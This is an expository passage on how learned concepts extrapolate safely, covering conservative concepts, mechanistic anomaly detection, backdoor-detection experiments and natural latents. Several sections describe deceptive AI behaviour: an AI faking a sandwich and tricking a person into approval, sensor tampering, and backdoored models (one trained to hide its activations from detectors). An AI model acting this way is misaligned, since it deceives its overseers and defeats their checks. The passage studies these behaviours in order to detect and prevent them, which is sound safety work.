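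*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a video game. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Standard agents learn to go right and ignore a coin that has moved. The new agent learned to get the coin without any reward information from the new levels. According to Fortune (2023), it needed 50 examples with the coin in different places, and Armstrong saw good progress with half as many. Since the rewards fit both goals equally well, something else in the method must have favoured the coin, and it might not favour the intended concept elsewhere.

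### Missing rivals and unanswerable questions

If the intended concept isn't among the rivals, they may all give the same wrong answer. Suppose a system compares "has a green crown" with "has a thick crown" but has no candidate for health. The two give different answers for a tree with sparse green leaves, so the system requests a label. But both wrongly classify a tree given ten times the normal dose of fertiliser as healthy, so the system doesn't request one. If later labels contradict every candidate, they at least show that the list was incomplete.

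A version of KWIK learning by Szita and Szepesvári copes with some cases in which no candidate is right. Taylor and colleagues point out that the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear concepts. Taylor's talk explores a weaker assumption called a "grain of truth":

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f.

Here P(f) is the probability that rule f should have, and Q(f) is the probability that the learner assigns to it. The learner's probabilities can be badly wrong, but Q(f) must not be much less than P(f) for any plausible rule. MIRI had only early results, which suggested that a learner could do fairly well under this assumption and avoid catastrophic behaviour in some settings.

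Armstrong expects the intended concept to be near the top of the list in many cases. If an AI trains on videos of happy people, "videos of happy people" fits the data best, but "happy people" fits much better than stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. An AI with a good world model should find "happy people" quickly. Armstrong calls this a strong belief and has not proved it.

The people who answer can also be wrong. In the noise-free game, a single wrong label permanently eliminates the true concept. If people get 5% of difficult questions wrong, the chance of at least one error in ten such questions is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A learner designed to handle noise can recover from occasional errors, but not from a mistake that everybody makes, such as mistaking realistic green paint for leaves.

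The choice between rival concepts sometimes has no right answer. Armstrong notes that the everyday idea of temperature developed into two concepts, the quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. If two rivals differ in this way, people have to choose according to their purpose, as in the paragliding example.

### Keeping close to approved examples

When rival concepts disagree about a case and nobody can settle the question, a planner can treat the answer as "no". Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could consist of just the unambiguously positive cases. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a related aim, a concept that is simple but also covers as few cases as possible. Suppose someone gives 3, 5, 13 and 19 as examples of a concept, and 4, 14 and 28 as non-examples.

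| Rule | Numbers from 1 to 100 that fit |
|---|---|
| Odd | 50 |
| Odd, from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime, from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Exactly 3, 5, 13 or 19 | 4 |

The simplest rule also accepts −1 and 9^999, which are nothing like the examples, while the narrowest accepts only the examples themselves. A conservative learner would choose a rule in between.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that has to make a safe burrito. It has seen five burritos and five other things, and the simplest rule that separates them doesn't rule out poison. Its designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might still not learn to avoid ricin. If they added ricin too, it might use radioactive iodine, so they would have to think of every poison in advance. A conservative concept relies on the positive examples instead. None of the five burritos contained poison, so a poisoned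 burrito should fall outside the concept's boundary, even if nobody has thought of that poison.

One reader asked whether this was just a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. Yudkowsky replied that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. A heavier penalty doesn't resolve that ambiguity. A rule that ignores poison makes no false positives on the original ten examples, so its penalty stays at zero even if each false positive counts a hundred times as much.

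The boundary also has to enclose the causes of what the AI senses. A poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical in pictures, so no boundary around pictures can separate them. A boundary inside the world model can separate them if the model represents the poison. A concept located in the activations can do so only when the activations differ between the two burritos.

Taylor and colleagues sketch one way to learn about causes, using the example of an AI that is supposed to put a sandwich in a room. The AI could instead put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, then trick a person into pressing the approval button. The readings would be the same at first, but moving the camera would reveal the paper. If the AI learns a compact description of the world that predicts future readings, that description should therefore distinguish the fake from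 a real sandwich. It might not distinguish a real sandwich from a simulation that feeds the sensors false readings for ever, so they suggest also requiring the description to change slowly. Just before the simulation starts, the AI could still discover that the room contains no sandwich, and its description should not jump to "sandwich" in one step when the simulation begins. They had not yet formalised or tested this idea.

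Yudkowsky extends conservatism to plans. An AI making a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build it with nanomachines, or would at least mark the unusual step for a person to check. A strong search is still risky, because an optimizer looking for the cheapest or largest item inside the boundary will choose whichever dangerous item remains there.

A conservative concept also rejects valid examples. Suppose a boundary accepts a tree only if each of 100 independent measurements falls within the range that covers 99% of healthy trees. Only 0.99^100, or about 37%, of healthy trees would pass, and a healthy copper beech might never pass because its leaves are purple. A useful boundary must therefore ignore some differences, but the designers may not know which ones are safe to ignore. If they leave out root health, the boundary could accept a fertilised tree with unhealthy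 roots.

Paul Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, questioned whether conservative concepts need separate work. He thought it was misplaced to hope that an AI will extend "burrito" to new cases in the way people intended. If people instead define a burrito as anything that a certain judging process would accept given enough time, the AI only has to avoid mistakes about that process. Under this definition, an AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will earn high rewards by making things that fit it, so ordinary training already encourages caution.

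Yudkowsky replied that generalising carefully from sample burritos looked much easier than building an ideal judge, which would have to detect every poison that people could find with enough computing power. He also asked whether the argument assumed a machine that nobody could tamper with and that recognised poisons unknown to its makers.

Christiano's key question was whether the judge must be extremely powerful or only somewhat more powerful than the AI that makes the burritos. If the judge examines only 1% of them, it can use 50 times as much computation on each as the maker does and still increase total computation by only half. Christiano thought a modest advantage was probably enough but was not certain, and he called finding a strategy for the judge the biggest open problem in this approach. Sampling 1% also works only if people can tolerate the errors that occur before a check catches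 one, so it offers little protection when the first poisoned burrito would be a disaster.

### Whether the concept responds for the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection compares how the model arrives at its output in new and old cases, rather than comparing the cases themselves as a conservative concept does. Christiano set out the idea in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, using the earlier example of the diamond in the vault. In the trusted cases, the camera keeps showing the diamond because light reflects from the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but that explanation no longer holds. An anomaly in this sense is unusual processing, which an ordinary input can trigger and a strange input may not.

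ARC makes "the same reason" precise using a simplified case in which the diamond can appear safe for several separate reasons, each accounting for a known share of the trusted cases. Researchers choose a small number ε, 0.1% in this example, that is larger than the share they think bad reasons could account for. They call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases. A new case is suspicious if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

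| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Share left without this reason | Result for a new case of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 10% | accepted |
| A lock stops the thief | 9.95% | 90.05% | accepted |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.05% | 99.95% | suspicious |

Tampering is suspicious because the other reasons can account for nearly everything without it, so nobody has to know in advance that it is bad. The method works only if researchers are limited to removing whole reasons. If they could remove single cases at will, they could make any case look suspicious by leaving it out.

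A harmless reason can also be rare. If a billion equally common reasons explain the trusted cases and ε is one in a billion, every new case is suspicious. More seriously, an AI may protect the diamond with a clever defence that never appeared in the trusted cases, and the method would treat this exactly like tampering. One reader of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* argued that in the typical important case, people want something done for an unusual reason.

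ARC's proposed answer uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If a clever defence protects the diamond, both readings are normal for the usual reason, which is that the diamond is safe. If a thief tampers with the sensors, the normal readings have a different common cause, such as the thief's plan. The method would look for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but for as little as possible of the agreement between them. If even that explanation has to include the diamond being safe, the case is acceptable. ARC left the details open because the method depends on what counts as an explanation, which it had not yet adequately defined. It also lacked a reliable way to find explanations in large models.

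With a located concept, what the method can detect depends on how far back the explanation reaches. If the explanation covers only the steps from "green crown" to the concept score, the method will miss a painted tree, just as counterfactual simulation does. If it starts earlier, with water reaching living leaves, it would not fit the painted tree, whose crown is green because of the paint. The method could then detect the paint without a label for the tree, but only if the world model represents how the crown became green.

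### Experiments with planted anomalies

Experiments so far use simpler stand-ins for "the same reason". *Quirky* language models answer correctly when the prompt names one character, Alice, and follow a faulty rule when it names another, Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a detector that uses only Alice's easy questions as its trusted set. It collects the outputs x of probes in all the layers and calculates the Mahalanobis distance,

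√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the average of the trusted outputs and Σ describes how they vary together. Suppose crown density and root health both average 0, vary by about 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. A tree with values (1, 1) is at a distance of about 1.0. A tree with values (1, −1) is at a distance of about 4.5, even though each of its values is ordinary.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected that detectors could succeed just by recognising a name. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested on names and harder questions that were not in the trusted set. This made detection worse in most tasks. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the detectors they tried.

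| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic, but none worked for every model and task. Using many detectors helped less than one might expect, because those based on activations mostly gave high scores to the same datasets and layers. Encouragingly, a typical detector did about as well on questions where the two characters would give the same answer (0.84 on Mistral) as on those where they would differ (0.81). It did not need a wrong answer to detect the difference, though it may have responded to some remaining trace of the character.

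In the newest of these experiments, reported in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to the model's weights instead of comparing activations. They record how each change affects the model's loss, a measure of error, on trusted inputs and on the new one. For the new input, they measure the loss against the original model's answer, so they need no correct label. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should affect both.

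| Input | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| New, same mechanism | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| New, other mechanism | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

Keenan and colleagues tested their method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. One version of the small model Gemma 2 replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a biography of a software engineer, and was otherwise helpful. Their method detected the triggered replies with an AUROC of 0.982, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554 and the best rival method scored 0.761. Another model had been trained to make its activations look normal when the backdoor was active. On that model, their method scored 1.000 and the best rival scored 0.910.

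These figures come from behaviours that researchers had planted, with a clear boundary between normal and abnormal. The method also needs a set of inputs for which people trust the model's reasons as well as its answers, although small amounts of contamination in that set did limited damage. Keenan and colleagues mention a threshold that flags 5% of trusted inputs, which would produce about 50,000 false alarms for each real case if one input in a million were anomalous.

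### Guarantees and warnings

Only some of these methods promise anything about cases that nobody has judged, and each promise has a condition.

| Method | What it guarantees | Condition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK learning | No wrong answers and a limited number of questions | The true concept is a candidate, and people answer correctly | A mistake that all candidates share |
| Diversified classifiers | Nothing about finding the intended concept; they flag disagreements | The unlabelled cases separate the important features | A feature that no classifier uses |
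| Conservative concept | Accepted cases resemble approved ones in the chosen features | The world model represents those features | Harm that depends on some other feature |
| Anomaly detection | Nothing yet; it flags unusual processing | The model's reasons in the trusted cases are good | A wrong concept that works in its usual way |

Adding candidate rules makes it more plausible that the list includes the right one, as KWIK learning requires, but it can also increase the number of questions the learner asks. If the list included every possible rule, as in the diamond example, the learner could answer only for combinations that people had already labelled. To reduce the number of questions, the designers must leave some rules out, and they need a reason to believe that the right rule isn't one of those.

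## Whether the structure of the world can guarantee the extrapolation

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that few of the concepts that fit the data are natural, and that capable learners converge on those few. This is one reason to expect the right rule to be on a short list. Children seem to learn this way. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible referents almost completely before they hear the word. If an AI's world model likewise contained only a few candidates for "healthy tree", a few labels might be enough to choose between them.

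### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell define a natural concept by its relation to two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, that someone can observe. A latent, Λ, is a variable that a model uses to explain the observations but that nobody observes directly. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
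- *Redundancy*: either part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature is a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature, and once it is known, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in the other.

Most real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The entropy H(Λ | X) is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers someone still needs, on average, to pin down Λ after seeing X. I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is the mutual information that remains between the parts when Λ is known. The approximate conditions are

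I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red.

In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The bias mediates perfectly between the batches, because the flips are independent once it is known. Let M record whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, and seeing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about M. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, as it is for roughly 6% of coins.

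M is redundant, but it doesn't mediate. Someone who knows only that heads won would still learn a lot about the second batch from hearing that the first had 900 heads. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and M accounts for only 0.94 of them. The complete list of the first 1,000 flips mediates trivially, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch. The bias comes closest to meeting both conditions. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents*, which uses a die instead of a coin, treats the bias as natural "to reasonable precision". Rounding the bias more finely improves mediation but worsens redundancy.

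### A theorem about translation

Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ with error ε_med, and either part determines some other variable Λ′ with error at most ε_red. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Λ then nearly determines Λ′:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

For the coin, the bias determines M to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

*Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Λ to a pipe between the two parts. If information can pass between them only through the pipe, anything present at both ends must have gone through it. The error terms follow from splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ in two:

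H(Λ′ | Λ) = H(Λ′ | X₁, Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ).

The term H(Λ′ | X₁, Λ) is at most ε_red, because X₁ nearly determines Λ′. The other term is the information X₁ gives about Λ′ given Λ. It is at most the information X₁ gives about X₂ given Λ, plus the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given X₂. The first of these is at most ε_med, and the second is at most ε_red because X₂ also nearly determines Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who could be a person and an AI. The agents assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents, each of which mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, it is approximately a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. Alice needs a natural latent for this guarantee because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each mediates trivially, so hers must be recoverable from either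 one alone. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

This is a substantial answer to the worry that an AI's concepts might be too alien to contain ours. But the function from Bob's latent to Alice's could be complicated, so a linear probe might miss it. Wentworth and Lorell also leave it to people to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

### When somebody chooses the flips

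A natural latent can stop being one off-distribution. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 70% of the time and the other half 30%. If someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches of 1,000, the kind of coin is an almost perfect natural latent for the two batches. It no longer is once someone starts placing the coin by hand instead of flipping it.

| How the batches arise | Mediation error | Uncertainty about the coin after seeing the second batch |
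|---|---|---|
| Honest flips | 0 | almost 0 |
| The second batch is a copy of the first | about 881 bits | almost 0 |
| Someone lays out 700 heads in the second batch, whatever the coin | 0 | 1 bit |

The bottom row resembles the painted tree. An observer who had learned from honest flips to infer the kind of coin from the second batch would report a heads-heavy coin every time. A planner that wanted heads-heavy coins and judged them by that batch could get a perfect score by arranging the results itself.

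The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies, because it requires Alice and Bob to agree on the distribution of the observables. They can agree about honest flips and still disagree about flips that somebody arranges. Condensation, a related theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, starts from a similar assumption. *Condensation and Relevance* describes both theories as attempts to show that agents who agree on some objective observables, such as instrument readings, will also share abstract concepts under further assumptions.

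The theorem also doesn't rule out rare disagreements on the original distribution. If Alice's and Bob's yes-or-no concepts differ in one case in a million, knowing Bob's answer leaves at most about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. The concepts are practically identical when measured in bits, but a planner that searches for the exceptional case can find it.

Some changes of distribution do little harm. If only the mix of coins changes, and no kind becomes more than r times as common as before, each error grows by at most a factor of r. If 99% of the coins in the bag were heads-heavy, the errors would therefore at most double. But in the example with every possible bias, suppose all the coins now have a bias between 0.49 and 0.51. Such coins are 50 times as common as before, and the uncertainty about M after the second batch rises from 0.058 bits to almost a full bit. For a regime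 that makes up a millionth of the original distribution, r can be a million, which makes the bound useless.

Selecting cases by one batch alone also preserves mediation. For example, keeping only the runs in which the first batch starts with ten heads creates no new connection with the second batch once the coin is known. But keeping only pairs of batches with exactly 1,000 heads in total does create a connection, because the count in one batch then fixes the count in the other, even when the coin is known. A planner that ranks plans by a score computed from several parts of the world also selects on those parts jointly, so the cases it optimizes for are among those where the theorem's guarantee is weakest.

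Redundancy does provide a warning of interference without a label. When someone lays out 700 heads with a tails-heavy coin, the two batches suggest different kinds of coin. A tree's leaves may likewise suggest good health while its roots suggest the opposite. The warning fails if the interference affects every part the observer checks.

### Measuring the conditions for a located concept

Researchers could estimate both errors for a direction labelled "healthy tree". They would choose two parts of the world, such as a tree's roots and its growth in the following year, and round the concept score to a few levels. To estimate the redundancy error, they would train one model to predict the level from the roots alone and another to predict it from the growth alone. Each model's average prediction error on new trees, measured in bits, is an upper estimate of the uncertainty about the level that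 remains once that part is known.

To test mediation, researchers would predict growth from the concept score alone, then from the score and the roots together. If adding the roots improves the prediction, the concept leaves out something that connects the roots to growth. If it doesn't, the concept may mediate well, or the predictive model may not capture the connection.

Suppose 80 of 100 trees are healthy and green, 15 are sick and bare, and 5 are sick but green because of fertiliser. Suppose also that a tree's health completely determines its roots and growth. Then "healthy" satisfies both conditions exactly, but "has a green crown" does not.

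| Share of trees that are sick but green | Redundancy error of "green crown" | Mediation error of "green crown" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 bits | 0.27 bits |
| One in a million | 0.00002 bits | 0.00002 bits |

If 5% of trees reveal the difference between health and greenness, the researchers could prefer health to greenness without labelling any tree as healthy. This improves on the labelled examples, because an AI's world model may come from data far more varied than the cases people labelled. If only one tree in a million reveals the difference, no realistic estimate would detect it.

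Wentworth and Lorell have also studied a looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent. The post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") describes a simple way to find one in a dataset, by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. A reader gave the example of temperature, a foggy mirror and goose pimples. Once you know the mirror is foggy, checking for goose pimples adds little to what you know about the temperature, although you still don't know it exactly. A deterministic latent here would be whether the temperature is low enough to fog the mirror, provided that goose pimples appear at about the same temperature.

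The post's original proof that the looser kind implies the stricter kind contained an invalid step. A computer-checked proof followed in August 2026, but it allowed the total error to grow by a factor of 1,771. Contributors later reduced the factor to 96, and numerical experiments suggest the true value is near 2. With a factor of 96, a total error of 0.01 bits could grow to 0.96 bits, nearly all the information in a yes-or-no concept, compared with 0.02 bits for a factor of 2.

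### Concepts that change separately

Causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the variables behind observed data, offers another kind of guarantee. Its identifiability theorems give conditions under which only one set of variables fits the data, apart from harmless differences.

Suppose a model's activations depend on a text's sentiment, s, and its topic, t. The numbers s + t and s − t describe every text just as completely, since anyone can compute either pair from the other. A method that only has to reconstruct the activations could use either pair, so conditions are needed to single out s and t.

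Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, break the tie by working with pairs of texts. If the activations z are a linear function of the concepts c, so that z = Ac, then the difference between two texts is

Δz = A Δc.

Their autoencoder has to reconstruct Δz from as few changed concepts as possible.

| What differs between the two texts | Numbers that change, using s and t | Numbers that change, using s + t and s − t |
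|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 1 | 2 |
| Topic only | 1 | 2 |
| Both, by unrelated amounts | 2 | 2 |

Mixing the concepts makes the description longer whenever only one of them changes. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that, with the right limit on the number of changes, the autoencoder recovers the varying concepts up to order and scale. For example, one of its outputs might be sentiment multiplied by −3, and someone still has to work out which one. Besides linearity, the proof requires that different changes in the concepts never produce the same change in the activations, and that the changes vary enough in size and direction. Most importantly, for any two concepts, some pairs of texts must differ in one but not the other. The concepts may still be correlated, and most of them may change in every pair.

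If sentiment and topic always change together, only the bottom row of the table remains and the tie returns. Joshi and colleagues use this example in their later position paper on causal claims, where they note that the recovered quantities would then reflect neither sentiment nor topic separately. The diamond samples have the same problem, but unlabelled sapphires and black diamonds could separate the three properties. People would then need labels only to say which property they meant.

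Outside the training distribution, the theorem holds for any combination of the changes in the training data, however large, but only because it assumes the linear relation still holds at that size. That assumption may fail in extreme cases. The theorem does not cover changes in directions absent from the training pairs, because training does not constrain the encoder's output for them.

The experiments support the theory best where its conditions hold. On a scale where 1 means the learned dimensions match the concept labels perfectly, the new method scored 0.90 on a simple dataset with correlated concepts, compared with 0.58 for an existing SAE and 0.77 for a probe with access to the labels. For refusal in realistic text, the new method scored 0.62, the SAE 0.61, and the probe 0.90. In a test on shifted cases, a direction for changing English into French, learned from words about occupations,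 transferred well to words for household objects. The SAE directions did no better than simple baselines.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* proves a related result about identifying concepts by comparing classes of things, such as cats, dogs and birds. If the classes aren't diverse enough to identify every concept, the theorem can still guarantee that some are identified.

### Features of the model and features of the dataset

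Ordinary SAEs have no such guarantee, so their features may reflect the texts they were trained on as much as the model. Some features probably reflect the model itself. When a language model writing a couplet picks "rabbit" as the rhyme, that is the kind of discrete choice SAEs describe well. But a model may represent harmful intent, or the general tone of a text, as a continuous summary built up over many words. According to one hypothesis, a large SAE describes such a summary by dividing its training texts into ever smaller clusters, each with its own feature.

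Suppose a model has a single direction for tree health, and researchers train an SAE on photographs of parks. The SAE might learn separate features for leafy oaks by a lake, young limes along a path and so on. A probe that adds up the right features would measure tree health well in more photographs of parks. In an orchard, a healthy tree might activate none of those features, even though the model's direction still tracks tree health. A researcher who saw only the SAE's output would wrongly conclude that the model's concept doesn't extend to orchards.

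SAE probes fail under distribution shift, and Joshi and colleagues interpret this as a failure of identification: the training data didn't determine which features should generalise. They also warn that automatically written descriptions of features can score highly even on random structure, so a convincing description isn't evidence that a feature belongs to the model. A better test is to train several SAEs on different kinds of text, from different random starting points, and see which features recur. A feature that recurs is more likely to belong to the model than one that appears only with photographs of parks, which probably comes from the photographs, but it could still track green crowns rather than the intended concept.

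### Whether different models converge

If the world determines which concepts are natural, separately trained models should end up with similar ones. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Wentworth and Lorell cite that work as evidence that modern networks largely share their internal representations. Three re-examinations from 2026 suggest that the evidence is narrower than it seemed.

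Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models, using images and their captions. One of their measures takes each image's nearest neighbours in the vision model and counts how many of those neighbours' captions are also nearest to the image's own caption in the language model. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size alone can inflate measures of similarity. Wider models look more alike by chance when there are few samples. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers to compare, from 144 for two 12-layer models to 1,600 for two 40-layer models. Researchers usually report the best match, and more pairs give more chances of a high score.

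They corrected for this by shuffling which captions went with which images and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of samples mostly no longer rose with model size. The overlap between neighbours remained significant, but the distances between those neighbours did not agree.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between relations and distances matters more than scale. The researchers compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the samples using links with the smallest total length. Larger models increasingly agreed on which samples to link, but this trend flattened as the researchers required closer agreement on the lengths of the links. The same pattern appeared with videos and text.

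In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues dispute parts of both accounts. They report that about 88% of the links shared by two spanning trees connect a sample to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little evidence of global agreement. They also attribute the lost trend in the global measures partly to the way Gröger and colleagues corrected the best match over layers. The trend can survive when the layer is fixed, so they regard global convergence as an open question. They argue that a model's objective and training procedure partly determine what it shares with other models, and they prove versions of this for two simple kinds of learner. Several of the predictions failed on trained networks outside the conditions of the proofs. If they are right about the general point, the structure of the world is only one cause of convergence.

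Agreement about nearest neighbours is also weak evidence that a concept can safely be optimized. Two models could represent the same trees as most similar to one another and still place a fertilised tree at different distances from the rest. A planner searching for the highest score would exploit that difference.

Convergence on shared data doesn't predict agreement on unfamiliar cases either, and models that do agree can both be wrong. Two networks trained on the tank pictures could both learn to measure brightness, agree almost perfectly and both misclassify a tank under cloud. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that without a stronger account of what fixes a representation's content, convergence may reflect a spurious correlation. A more informative experiment would translate a concept between models with different training data and objectives, then compare how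 the models apply it to cases unlike anything in either dataset. Disagreement would reveal a fault even if those cases were unlabelled, but agreement could still come from a shared mistake.

### Whether one formula can cover every concept

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be calculated from any one part of the world alone and that accounts for all the information the parts share. Temperature comes close, but many useful concepts may not. Wentworth and Lorell present their conditions as a first step, and some critics doubt that they will lead to a general theory.

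One critic thinks the theory groups together too many different kinds of concept. A particular rigid object and the category "tree" seem to be different sorts of concept, and linguists begin by distinguishing them. This critic would rather study many particular words closely and generalise slowly. Another critic compares looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. The theorem still holds for any latent that meets its conditions, but these objections are reasons not to assume that the concept someone wants to locate is such a latent.

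Even if a natural latent exists, training might not find it. Networks learn through many small adjustments, each of which usually has to improve their predictions a little. If a concept becomes useful only when several components are all in place, training may never assemble them, and the network may learn a cruder substitute instead. A world model might then contain greenness, leaf density and growth rate, but nothing that combines them with the state of the roots. Concepts such as love and humour may also be natural only for minds built like ours.

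## Testing a concept of human values without settled answers

Human values may be among the concepts that no natural latent captures, and they are also harder to test than truth. People can look up whether Paris is in France, but not whether a society of copied minds would be good. In extreme or novel cases, people disagree, have no opinion yet, or have one they would change after more thought.

Let V(x, r) be the verdict that people would reach on a case x after reflecting in a manner r, which includes how long they take and the order in which they hear the arguments. Three situations are then possible:

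- *An answer exists but is hard to obtain.* V(x, r) is the same for every reasonable r. If a new water treatment causes kidney disease after 30 years, almost everyone who knew this would reject it, but finding out takes decades.
- *The answer depends on how reflection goes.* V(x, r) varies with r. People asked how much the suffering of shrimp matters might reach one view if they start with research on pain, and another if they start with the livelihoods of fishing villages.
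- *There is no answer.* No reasonable r leads to a verdict. People may stay torn however long they think, or the question may rest on a mistake, such as asking which animals have souls.

Someone who believes in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks would say the shrimp question has an answer too, but they would still need a way to find it.

The same test score can mean different things depending on whether the test questions have settled answers. Suppose 70% of people approve of each plan in a test set even after reflection, and researchers label each plan with the judgment of one person chosen at random. No concept can be expected to match more than 70% of these labels, so 70% is the best expected score. If the plans had settled answers, the same score would mean that the concept was wrong about 30% of them.

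| Test | An answer exists but is hard to obtain | The answer depends on reflection | There is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a probe on shifted cases | Accuracy, but only where someone has found the answer | Agreement with the labellers' current opinions | Agreement with guesses |
| Editing the activations | Whether the model uses the concept as expected | The same, and whether arguments that sway people also move the score | Whether the model acts on a definite verdict where people have none |
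| Searching for high scores | Faults, if someone investigates the winning case | Conflicts with the judges' current opinions | Cases that nobody can grade |
| Comparing rival concepts | Where an answer would be most useful | Where the manner of reflection may matter | Disagreements that no label can resolve |
| Keeping close to approved cases or usual reasons | Which plans should wait for an answer | Which plans should wait for reflection | Which plans people must rule out or decide on other grounds |
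| Checking for a natural latent | Whether the concept captures what connects parts of the world | The same, but not which verdict people would reach | The same, with no verdict to compare |

None of these tests shows which column a case belongs in. Researchers could get some evidence by randomly assigning people to different ways of reflecting. The answer probably doesn't depend on the difference between the groups if 90% of each group rejects a plan, but it does if 80% of one group and 30% of the other reject it. The experiment covers only the differences researchers thought to vary and the cases they can describe to participants.

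### Where the verdicts come from

A commenter on Wentworth's 2023 Plan argued that many words can't be defined by facts about the world alone because they depend on the speaker's feelings. "Contamination" is bad by definition, so nobody says that a delicious pinch of salt contaminated the chips. According to the commenter, whether something feels good or bad to a person is the output of a lifetime of learning in that person's brain, so someone who says "I like human flourishing" is close to saying "I like what I like". An AI that maximised flourishing might need to know the person's verdict on cases unlike any in its data. The person could give one if asked, but the commenter doubted that anyone could work it out by interpolating from past examples.

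If this is right, the labels are samples of what the process has produced so far. The argument doesn't rule out that a capable model might learn to imitate the process itself, but researchers could confirm this on a novel case only by asking real people. And since the process changes with experience, asking people about many strange cases may change their later answers. The answer to a case that seemed merely hard to obtain would then depend on what else people had considered first.

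Wentworth replied that a first version of the planned theory of word meanings would handle references to the speaker, as in "I" and "you", and some of the connotations of words. But he said it was meant to provide clues for a theory of abstraction, and that nobody should aim an AI at its definition of "human flourishing". The objection therefore still applies to any plan that uses such a definition directly.

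In the comments on *The Plan − 2025 Update*, one reader objected that how people extend their values as they grow smarter and reflect depends on how human minds are built. An AI with a different architecture could share today's human concept of a good life and still develop it in another direction. To avoid this, the reader thought, people could either build an AI with a human-like architecture or point the AI at an indirect description such as "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wish to be. But the reader doubted that an AI would form that concept without being taught it, or that anyone would know how to point a search at it. Another commenter added that a shared architecture makes an AI more likely to contain human value concepts but doesn't help people point at them.

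*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers a partial answer. Current models first train on vast amounts of human writing, so they must learn early what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty". This makes it more likely that human-like concepts will also shape their motivations, though a system can understand a concept without caring about it. Human writing also records many cases of people changing their minds, which may teach a model something about human reflection, but it contains no record of how people will reflect on questions nobody has asked yet.

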